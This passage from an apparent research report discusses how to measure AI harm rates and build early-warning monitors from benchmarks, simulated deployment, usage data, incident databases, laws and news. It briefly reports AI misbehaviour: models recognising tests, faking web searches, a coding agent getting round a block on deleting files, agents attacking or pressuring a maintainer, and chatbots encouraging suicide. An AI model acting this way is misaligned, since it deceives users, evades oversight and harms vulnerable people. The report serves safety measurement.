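Comparing whole years also hides the decline in the second half of 2025. Under the study's assumptions, there were roughly 150,000 harmful conversations a week in July and about 29,000 a week in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024. The annual total still rose, so an analyst comparing quarters would have reached a much more encouraging conclusion than one comparing years.

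The estimate also treats all chatbots like ChatGPT. Most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers, and companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with them. If those apps gave bad answers more often, or improved more slowly, the average would not show it.

### What could take the place of a temperature model?

The case study had to borrow numbers from several kinds of source because no single one measures how often AI fails in real use. There are four main candidates, though the last measures exposure rather than the hazard:

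| Candidate | What it measures | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Failures on a fixed set of prompts | Often anyone | The prompts differ from real use, and models may recognise a test |
| Simulated use | A new model's failures when it continues real past conversations | Mainly the developer | Use changes, and the sample misses rare failures |
| Monitoring of real conversations | Signs of trouble in what users and models write | The company | Definitions and detection methods change |
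| Published usage data | How much people use AI, where and for what | Anyone | It covers only some products and users |

Benchmark scores are the easiest figures to get, but probably the worst guide to how often a failure occurs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared several kinds of test at OpenAI. They asked a model to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but did so for only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual, so its score could understate how often it fails.

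The same researchers studied a more realistic method. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about which tools it had used. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

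When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, covered only some of the 20 kinds. On the kinds they covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, barely better than chance.

But for GPT-5.4, the simulation didn't clearly beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more useful where behaviour changed a lot, beating the simple forecast in 8 of 11 such categories.

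Its worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

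Simulated use has two limits that better engineering may not remove. First, very rare failures seldom appear in a sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Second, the researchers used the same automated grader for the forecast and for the check after release. If the grader misses half of all deceptive replies, both rates will be half what they should be, and the forecast will still look accurate.

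Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method without a company's permission. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Of the four candidates, simulated use seems the closest to a temperature model, because researchers can make a numerical forecast and then check it.

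### What can a company learn from real conversations?

A company that monitors real conversations can see how people use its product rather than guess. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is the best-known result. Among 850 million weekly users, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. The company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT.

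These estimates include people whom no newspaper would write about, but they don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT. Someone may have been suicidal before opening the app, and the conversation may have helped. The records also can't show what the person did afterwards.

The estimates are sensitive to small errors because the conversations are so rare. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal intent, and the detection system flags all of them but also 1 in 2,000 of the others. It would flag 0.15% of users, 50% more than the true number. OpenAI accepts some false positives so that the system doesn't miss too many real cases. It also expects to change its definitions and methods, so a later figure of 0.20% wouldn't necessarily mean that more users were in danger.

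Judging the replies is also hard. Clinicians who rated whether the model's answers in these areas were acceptable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Because only OpenAI has the conversations, nobody else can recalculate its estimates with a different definition.

### Does published usage data measure the right exposure?

Usage data has improved a lot in 2026. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 by topic, age group and whether they were for work. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so it would be a poor basis for calculating rates of harm at work.

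In August, OpenAI began publishing figures on how people use ChatGPT in each country. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), images and other media account for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Comparisons of harm from fake images between countries should therefore divide by media messages rather than all messages. OpenAI's map of overall use ranks countries by messages per person. A rank can't serve as the denominator of a harm rate, because a country can climb several places after a small increase in use.

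Anthropic's published figures have a similar problem. *Economic Index geography* reports that the United States accounts for 21.6% of Claude use, but that share could fall even if American use doubled, if use in other countries grew faster. The data do help show what people are exposed to, since Anthropic (2026) found that Claude use remained concentrated in certain tasks, most of them related to coding.

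For some harms, the people at risk aren't the system's users. The girls in Almendralejo had never used the app that made fake nude images of them, and a person can lose money to a deepfake scam without ever opening a chatbot. Scam harms should be measured against the number of people scammers try to deceive, which no AI company publishes.

Without such data, researchers have to find substitutes. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes by counting the "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and halving each star's weight every 24 months. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to correct for media attention. After these adjustments, the rise in deepfake incidents seemed to begin in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged.

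Neither substitute is convincing. A star shows that a programmer liked a tool, not how many fake videos people made with it. The correction for attention may also remove some of the real increase, because more deepfakes would lead more people to search for the word.

### Incidents have grown more slowly than use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to combine many such sources into a single comparison, something like deaths per mile driven but for advanced AI. Their report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is about insurance for AI, and the lead author works for a company in that business.

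They built one index for incidents and one for use, setting each data series to 1 in 2023 or the first year available:

- The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic. The disclosures include banned accounts and reports of child sexual abuse material.
- The usage index averages five series: Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, ChatGPT's daily messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. Business spending counts twice, because the other series mostly reflect consumers.

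By 2025, the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions.

They conclude that use is growing much faster than incidents, but they don't claim to have measured how safe AI is. They consider the incident index the weaker of the two because it combines actual harm, misuse that companies blocked, and unproven accusations. The comparison has only three yearly data points, and several series lack data for 2023. It also can't show whether the incidents have become more severe.

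Leaving out one series at a time shows whether the result depends on any single source, but it can't detect a bias that several sources share. The researchers suspect there is such a bias, with the AI Incident Database missing a growing share of incidents as AI failures become routine. If the overall chance of an incident entering the index had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level, changes in reporting would explain the whole decline in the ratio, and AI would be as harmful per use as before.

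A narrower comparison shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and related reports grew by a factor of 5.1 while ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. This comparison has the advantage of using one company's records throughout, but it isn't a harm rate either, because a company that gets better at finding abuse will report more of it even if its users behave as before.

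The index is therefore reasonable evidence that a rise in reported incidents doesn't prove AI is becoming more dangerous, but weak evidence that AI is becoming safer.

### Could mandatory reports fill the gap?

Self-driving cars show how useful mandatory reporting can be. Mengesha and colleagues compared the federal crash reports described earlier with miles driven, which they estimated from industry figures. Crashes nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The method gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

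Even here, the number of miles is uncertain. The researchers calculated the 2025 total from the mileage of one company, Waymo, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The lower share would give a rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles and the higher one about 7.5. Both rates are below 9.4, so the conclusion holds with either share.

California also makes companies that test self-driving cars report their miles. Abraham and colleagues used those miles to adjust the AI Incident Database's count for December 2020 to November 2024. The raw count was flat. Incidents per mile appeared to fall, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

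The new laws on AI incidents are much narrower:

- In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" report to the EU's AI Office. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, nobody has a duty to combine these reports or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms.
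- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It gives large developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
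- Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the California and New York laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and neither requires the reports to be made public. A break-in by an AI model might qualify, but a chatbot's failure to discourage one person from self-harm or a bank's unfair credit score probably wouldn't.

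These reports could still help regulators notice a dangerous failure that no journalist knows about. They can't do for AI what crash reports do for self-driving cars, because outsiders won't see them and they leave out most everyday harms. To calculate a harm rate, regulators would also need to know how much people used each system.

Insurance claims could be another independent record, since insurers have their own reasons to investigate a loss. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents, and that the US government set up a voluntary, anonymised reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation. But most insured AI losses currently fall under ordinary policies that don't mention AI, so an insurer could pay for the damage without recording that an AI system caused it.

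## Could a combined monitor warn early enough to act?

A news report gives early warning of an AI harm if it reaches someone who can act before most of the harm has happened. Suicides and delusions linked to chatbots are a good test case because the first reports are more than three years old and we know what followed.

### From a Belgian widow to a company's own figures

In late March 2023, the La Libre newspaper article *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* described a Belgian man in his thirties who had become extremely anxious about the climate. He talked to Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai, for six weeks and then killed himself. His widow gave the newspaper the chat logs.

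The first reactions came within days. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), Chai added a crisis support message that appeared when users discussed suicide. When Vice's reporters tried the updated app, it still gave them dangerous information when asked. De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) describes a similar test with a similar result. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports that Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation called the death a grave precedent.

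So the news reached the company, a government and the public, and it led to a product change and some informal tests. But Chai had only about 5 million users, and the warning didn't clearly apply to anyone else. Vice contrasted Eliza with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which their developers had trained not to present themselves as having emotions. Some headlines wrongly blamed ChatGPT. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) correctly gives the model as GPT-J in its summary but calls the chatbot "ChatGPT-based" in its explanation. Someone at OpenAI could have noticed the error and concluded that the story had nothing to do with their product.

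The next well-known cases took much longer to become public. The 14-year-old who used Character.AI died in February 2024, but most people learned of it in October, when his mother sued. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, died on 11 April 2025, according to AI Incident Database's *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation*, and his case became public through a lawsuit in late August.

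This table gives an early, well-documented example of each step:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Late March 2023 | A newspaper reports a suicide linked to a chatbot |
| 27 and 30 March 2023 | Dates on the AI Incident Database and OECD entries |
| Within days | Chai changes its app, and journalists test it |
| May 2025 | *Rolling Stone* reports on ChatGPT users with delusions |
| August 2025 | A psychiatrist's test of ten chatbots appears in the medical press |
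| September 2025 | *The Psychogenic Machine* introduces a benchmark on delusions |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of suicidal intent or psychosis |

The dates on the database entries may not be the days the entries became public, so they don't show how soon a reader could have learned of the harm from them.

Psychiatric Times (2025) describes a test in which a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy to ten chatbots. Several urged him to kill himself. The test needed no special access, so someone could have run it in 2023.

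About 31 months passed between the Belgian report and OpenAI's published estimates, and most of the exposure came in that period. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that US users had about 16 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 2025. The news came early enough to act on in this case, but nobody had the job of checking whether other companies' chatbots had the same problem.

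It's less clear how much harm an earlier check would have prevented. GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, came out in May 2024, so a test of ChatGPT in spring 2023 would have covered a different model. Testers would have had to repeat the test with every release. We also know about this case because the danger turned out to be real, and choosing it in hindsight makes the news look more reliable than it was.

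Nobody seems to have counted how many similar alarms were false. Vice's article alone mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling people it wanted to be alive and the companion app Replika sending users unwanted sexual messages. The AI Incident Database's page on the Belgian case, *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot*, also links to a report that GPT-4 had posed as a blind person to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA. That may have looked like a curiosity in 2023, but in 2026 a model in a British government test invented people to pressure a software maintainer. An alarm can look false for years, so any count of false alarms depends on its cutoff date.

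### Three decades of looking for epidemics in the news

Public health agencies have much more experience with this kind of monitoring. ProMED, which started in 1994, sends out outbreak reports that specialists have checked and commented on. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) has scanned the news since 1997. HealthMap automatically collects online reports and maps them, and the World Health Organization (WHO) now leads a shared system called Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS).

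News has helped to find outbreaks. *Hot spots in a wired world* (Heymann and Rodier, 2001) reports that the WHO verified 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001, and that GPHIN had picked up 56% of them first.

The gain in time is harder to measure. In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010), Chan, Brewer and colleagues studied outbreaks the WHO had announced. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days in 1996 to 13.5 days in 2009. Online news probably contributed, but better laboratories and new international rules may have too. The improvement in discovery time was statistically significant in only one WHO region, the Western Pacific.

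In a direct comparison, *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) found a much smaller lead, with informal sources such as news reports on average 1.26 days ahead of official ones.

False alarms were common. During the bird flu outbreak of early 2004, the WHO's Western Pacific office followed up 40 rumours and confirmed nine, a precision of about 23%, according to *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* (Samaan, Patel and colleagues, 2005). The office still found the work useful because confirming a rumour led to quick action and disproving one spared countries an expensive response.

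News monitoring can seem to give earlier warning than it does, as it did in the West African Ebola epidemic. HealthMap flagged the outbreak in Guinea on 14 March 2014, nine days before the WHO announced it publicly. But Leetaru (2014), in *Why Big Data Missed the Early Warning Signs of Ebola*, points out that the news report covered an announcement Guinea's own government had made the day before. The first known patient had fallen ill in December 2013, so the virus had spread for about three months without appearing in the news that HealthMap collected.

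A system can also find the right story without warning anyone effectively. Canada's auditor general reported in 2021 that GPHIN had included the Wuhan pneumonia cases in a daily report to officials but never issued a formal alert. This resembles the Belgian case, where the information was public but the next step was missing.

People monitoring AI harm would probably have worse precision than the WHO's office did, because a laboratory can test a patient for bird flu, but there is no comparable test for whether a chatbot caused a suicide. But they can often try the product themselves within an hour of reading the news.

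### Are social media posts faster than news?

The OECD's monitor processes events when they are one to four days old, but social media posts can appear within minutes of a failure. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to use such posts to find *scheming*, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

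They searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or shock, and include either an image or a link to a shared conversation. The researchers then narrowed the posts down:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model didn't rule out | 183,420 |
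| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence of scheming | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

That is about one incident for every 4,900 posts. Many involved coding agents. One agent, blocked from deleting files, found another way to delete them. Another proposed a change to a widely used software library and published a blog post attacking the maintainer when he rejected it. The researchers say the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of these incidents.

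Most of the evidence is fairly weak. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted, which allows for partial evidence or some doubts about credibility. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. Users can fake screenshots or mistake an ordinary error for deception. Some of the examples also rely on the AI "admitting" its motives when confronted, which isn't good evidence of what caused the behaviour.

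The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the scoring, but 52 chosen posts can't show how many of the 895 reports were wrong. If Claude wrongly accepted just 1 in 400 of the 183,420 posts, about 460 reports would be false, roughly half the total.

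Shaffer Shane and colleagues also didn't measure how much earlier than the news their method would have detected incidents. They collected posts over five months and analysed them. At least one of their cases, a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, came from a Reuters report. Social media and news overlap, so a post and an article about the same event shouldn't count as two independent sources.

Social media seems most useful for failures of coding tools, whose users are often on X and know what a normal error looks like. It would have helped less with the chatbot suicides, because the people at greatest risk were talking to a chatbot in private, and the families of those who died were more likely to go to a lawyer or a newspaper than to post a screenshot.

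### How a combined monitor could work

The following design is a proposal. It combines methods from the sources in this and earlier sections, and nobody has tested the combination.

The monitor would divide AI use into cells, much as the heat audit divided the world into grid squares and quarters. Each cell would cover one kind of harm, one type of product, one country or language, and one quarter. One cell might cover self-harm linked to Polish-language companion chatbots in the first quarter of 2027.

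Two teams would then assess each cell. One would use model tests, simulated conversations and usage data to estimate how many harmful failures to expect. The other would look for credible reports of actual harm. They would work separately because a tester who has just read about a suicide may judge a chatbot reply more harshly than they otherwise would.

There are four possible results, as in the comparison of heat reports with temperatures:

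| | News reports harm | News reports no harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests or usage data show a problem** | Act to reduce the harm, and estimate how many people it affects | Look for victims in other records, and fix the failure without waiting for them |
| **Tests and usage data show no problem** | Verify the report, then write a new test and try it on all similar products | Search actively where use is high, and check a random sample of the rest |

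By October 2025, news reports, lawsuits and OpenAI's own data all pointed to a problem with chatbots and suicide. More evidence that the problem existed would have added little. The useful questions were how many people it affected and whether OpenAI's changes were working.

Sometimes only tests or usage data will show a problem. In the AI break-ins of 2026, company records showed failures before any journalist knew about them. A lack of news coverage shouldn't lower the priority of such a case, since many harms are never reported. The news team could look for complaints or contact organisations that might have been affected.

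**Only news.** Liang and colleagues dropped this combination from their heat audit, but for AI it may be the most valuable of the four, because it can reveal a failure that no test covers. The Belgian case belonged here in March 2023. The teams could respond in this order:

1. Check the report against chat logs, court papers or interviews, and record which product and model were involved.
2. Write down how the harm happened. In the Belgian case, a man became dependent on a chatbot over six weeks, and it then encouraged his suicidal thoughts.
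3. Turn that into a test, with simulated conversations long enough for the problem to develop.
4. Run the test on every widely used product of the same type, and again on each new version.
5. If no product fails, look at how people used the system. The harm may come from there, as it did with the false gun alert near Baltimore.

The important step missing in 2023 was the fourth. A newspaper can test one app in an afternoon, but it has no reason to repeat the test on every new model for three years.

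If **neither** team finds harm in a cell, the cell could be safe, or both teams could be missing something. Usage data can help distinguish the two. Suppose there are 100 reports of a harm for every billion conversations in well-covered languages, and people have 50 million conversations in Polish. If the rates of harm and reporting were the same in Polish, we would expect five reports, and the chance of getting none would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Getting none would therefore suggest a coverage gap, unless the product is safer in Polish, and would justify searching Polish sources.

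If the expected number of reports were one, the chance of seeing none would be about 37%, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence of a gap. The calculation can therefore find gaps for fairly common harms in widely used languages, but it can't do much for a small country or a rare harm. The monitor would also need to search a random sample of the cells with no reports.

The biggest practical obstacle is that companies hold most of the usage data, while outsiders collect most of the reports. A company could run the whole monitor for its own products but not for its competitors'. A regulator or an independent institute could compare companies, but only if those companies shared enough data.

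### When should the alarm go off?

A monitor that sounds an alarm at a fixed number of reports will go off more often as journalists write more about AI. One solution is to compare the number of reports with the amount of AI news.

Suppose a harm normally accounts for 4 of every 1,000 AI news events, and there are 1,000 such events in a month. If the reports arrive independently, the chance of ten or more is about 0.8%, so ten is a reasonable threshold. If the total then grows to 2,500 events a month, we would expect ten reports even if the harm's share had not changed, and the old threshold would set off an alarm in more than half of months. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%, the threshold has to rise to 19.

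Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with the growth in posts. The posts they collected produced 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of about 1.7. Growth in posts alone would have raised the count to about 111, so 319 would clearly have triggered an alarm. The extra incidents may reflect much heavier use of agents rather than models becoming more prone to scheming, because several popular coding agents came out during those months.

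Adjusting for the amount of news can also hide a real increase. If a wave of product launches doubles AI news from 1,000 events a month to 2,000, the threshold rises from 10 to 16, although the launches themselves may have exposed more people to harm. It would therefore be a bad idea to use this rule alone, and three others would help:

- One verified death or serious injury of a new kind should trigger a review, whatever the statistics say.
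- The monitor should count people harmed rather than articles or database entries.
- It should date each case by when the harm happened, so that an old case doesn't look like a new one.

The last two rules would prevent some mistakes. OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026) records the suicide of a 14-year-old Character.AI user as an incident in March 2026, but this seems to be the death from February 2024. Ten days later, the monitor added OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), which is about research on past conversations. An alarm based on the number of entries would have counted two new incidents, even though there may have been no new victims.

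Checking many combinations of harm and country also produces many false alarms. Monthly checks for 20 kinds of harm in 50 countries add up to 12,000 comparisons a year, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 120 false alarms. That number is manageable if each alarm leads to a few hours of checking, but not if each leads to a public warning.

The threshold should therefore depend on the response. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting would prevent. If a new test costs €10,000 and would prevent €1 million of harm when the alarm is real, it is worth running even if only 1 in 50 alarms is real. If withdrawing the product costs €500,000 and would prevent the same harm, it is worthwhile only if the alarm is more likely real than not. At the WHO's 23% precision, the test would easily be worth running, but the withdrawal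 would not be justified.

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident is serious enough to need international coordination. They drew the criteria from AI laws, the EU's code of practice and incident systems in other industries. Such criteria could be used to decide who to tell about an alarm once the monitor has confirmed it.

### Closing the coverage gaps

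More news from the same outlets would mostly add more reports of the same harms. Other sources could fill particular gaps, though each has its own delays and biases:

| Source | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local-language outlets | Cases that foreign media ignore | Misses harms that local journalists also miss |
| Planned searches | Cases in countries or topics with few reports | Finds more wherever people search more |
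| User surveys | Common harms that develop slowly | Too small to find rare harms |
| Complaints | Losses and unfair decisions | Many victims don't complain or don't know AI was involved |
| Court records | Detailed evidence, including chat logs | Slow, and limited to people who can sue |

Local-language news would probably give the most additional warning for the least money. The Belgian story appeared first in French and reached English-language media within days, but it was dramatic and ran in a national newspaper. Less dramatic cases, like Kosovo's fake election videos, may never be reported in English. Language models can now read local news in most languages cheaply, so the main cost is finding the outlets and checking what the models extract.

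Planned searches work best if the searchers record where they looked, for how long, and when they found nothing. Without those records, analysts can't tell whether a country with 15 incidents is dangerous or was just searched more thoroughly. With them, analysts could compare countries by the number of incidents found per hour of searching.

Surveys can measure how many people use AI as well as how many are harmed. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week. In another, from spring 2025, 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, and 12% did so for emotional support. Researchers could ask the same people whether they had lost sleep, stopped seeing friends or followed bad advice.

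A survey of 2,000 people reveals little about rare harms. If none of the 2,000 reports a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 150,000 people among 100 million users. Surveys also miss people who have died, so a monitor needs coroners' and court records for the most serious cases.

Court records help a monitor find more cases, but they do less to help it find them sooner. The lawsuits over the two American teenagers became public roughly eight months after one death and four and a half months after the other. Complaints are faster, and a regulator could ask on every complaint form whether the person thinks AI was involved. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and it plans to add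 court rulings and regulators' decisions.

Local news and complaints are probably the best place to start for early warning, and courts and surveys for measuring how much harm occurred.

### Do AI companies have to read the news?

In the European Union, some companies have agreed to do this under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The code's part on safety and security, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models.

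Signatories commit to looking for serious incidents that involve their models. Under Measure 9.1, they will check news coverage, police reports, social media, academic papers and databases of AI incidents. They will also tell users and other companies how to report incidents.

Once a company knows that its model was involved in an incident, or has reasonable grounds to suspect it, the deadline for a first report to the authorities depends on the harm:

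- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A company could therefore have to report a suicide within ten days. But the ten days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so if it is late to find the news coverage, its report will be late too. The measure on media reports doesn't specify how often companies must search, in which languages, or how to judge whether an article is credible.

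The code also gives companies a reason to learn from their competitors' failures. Companies had no such reason in 2023. Now they have to reassess their safety framework if serious incidents involving their own "or similar models" suggest that a risk has become unacceptable. Reviewing incident databases is one of the suggested ways to study a risk before testing a model for it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these commitments. It lists "notification from regulators or the press" among the ways OpenAI may learn of an incident, along with automated monitoring, employees and user feedback. Being contacted by a journalist is different from searching the news, but OpenAI also mentions reviewing activity outside its own platform, which could include news. The framework doesn't specify languages or outlets.

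OpenAI's public framework also lists only four categories of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harm to users' mental health isn't one of them. The framework's examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's internal incident response plan is broader, so the company may still investigate a single suicide, but the public framework doesn't commit it to looking for a pattern of suicides.

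Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes ways for outsiders to report security flaws and other safety problems, and says the company updates its detection methods as use of its models changes. The reporting channels depend on someone contacting Anthropic, which a grieving family in another country may not think to do.

The code's drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Chai, whose model was based on the much smaller GPT-J, would almost certainly not have been one of them.
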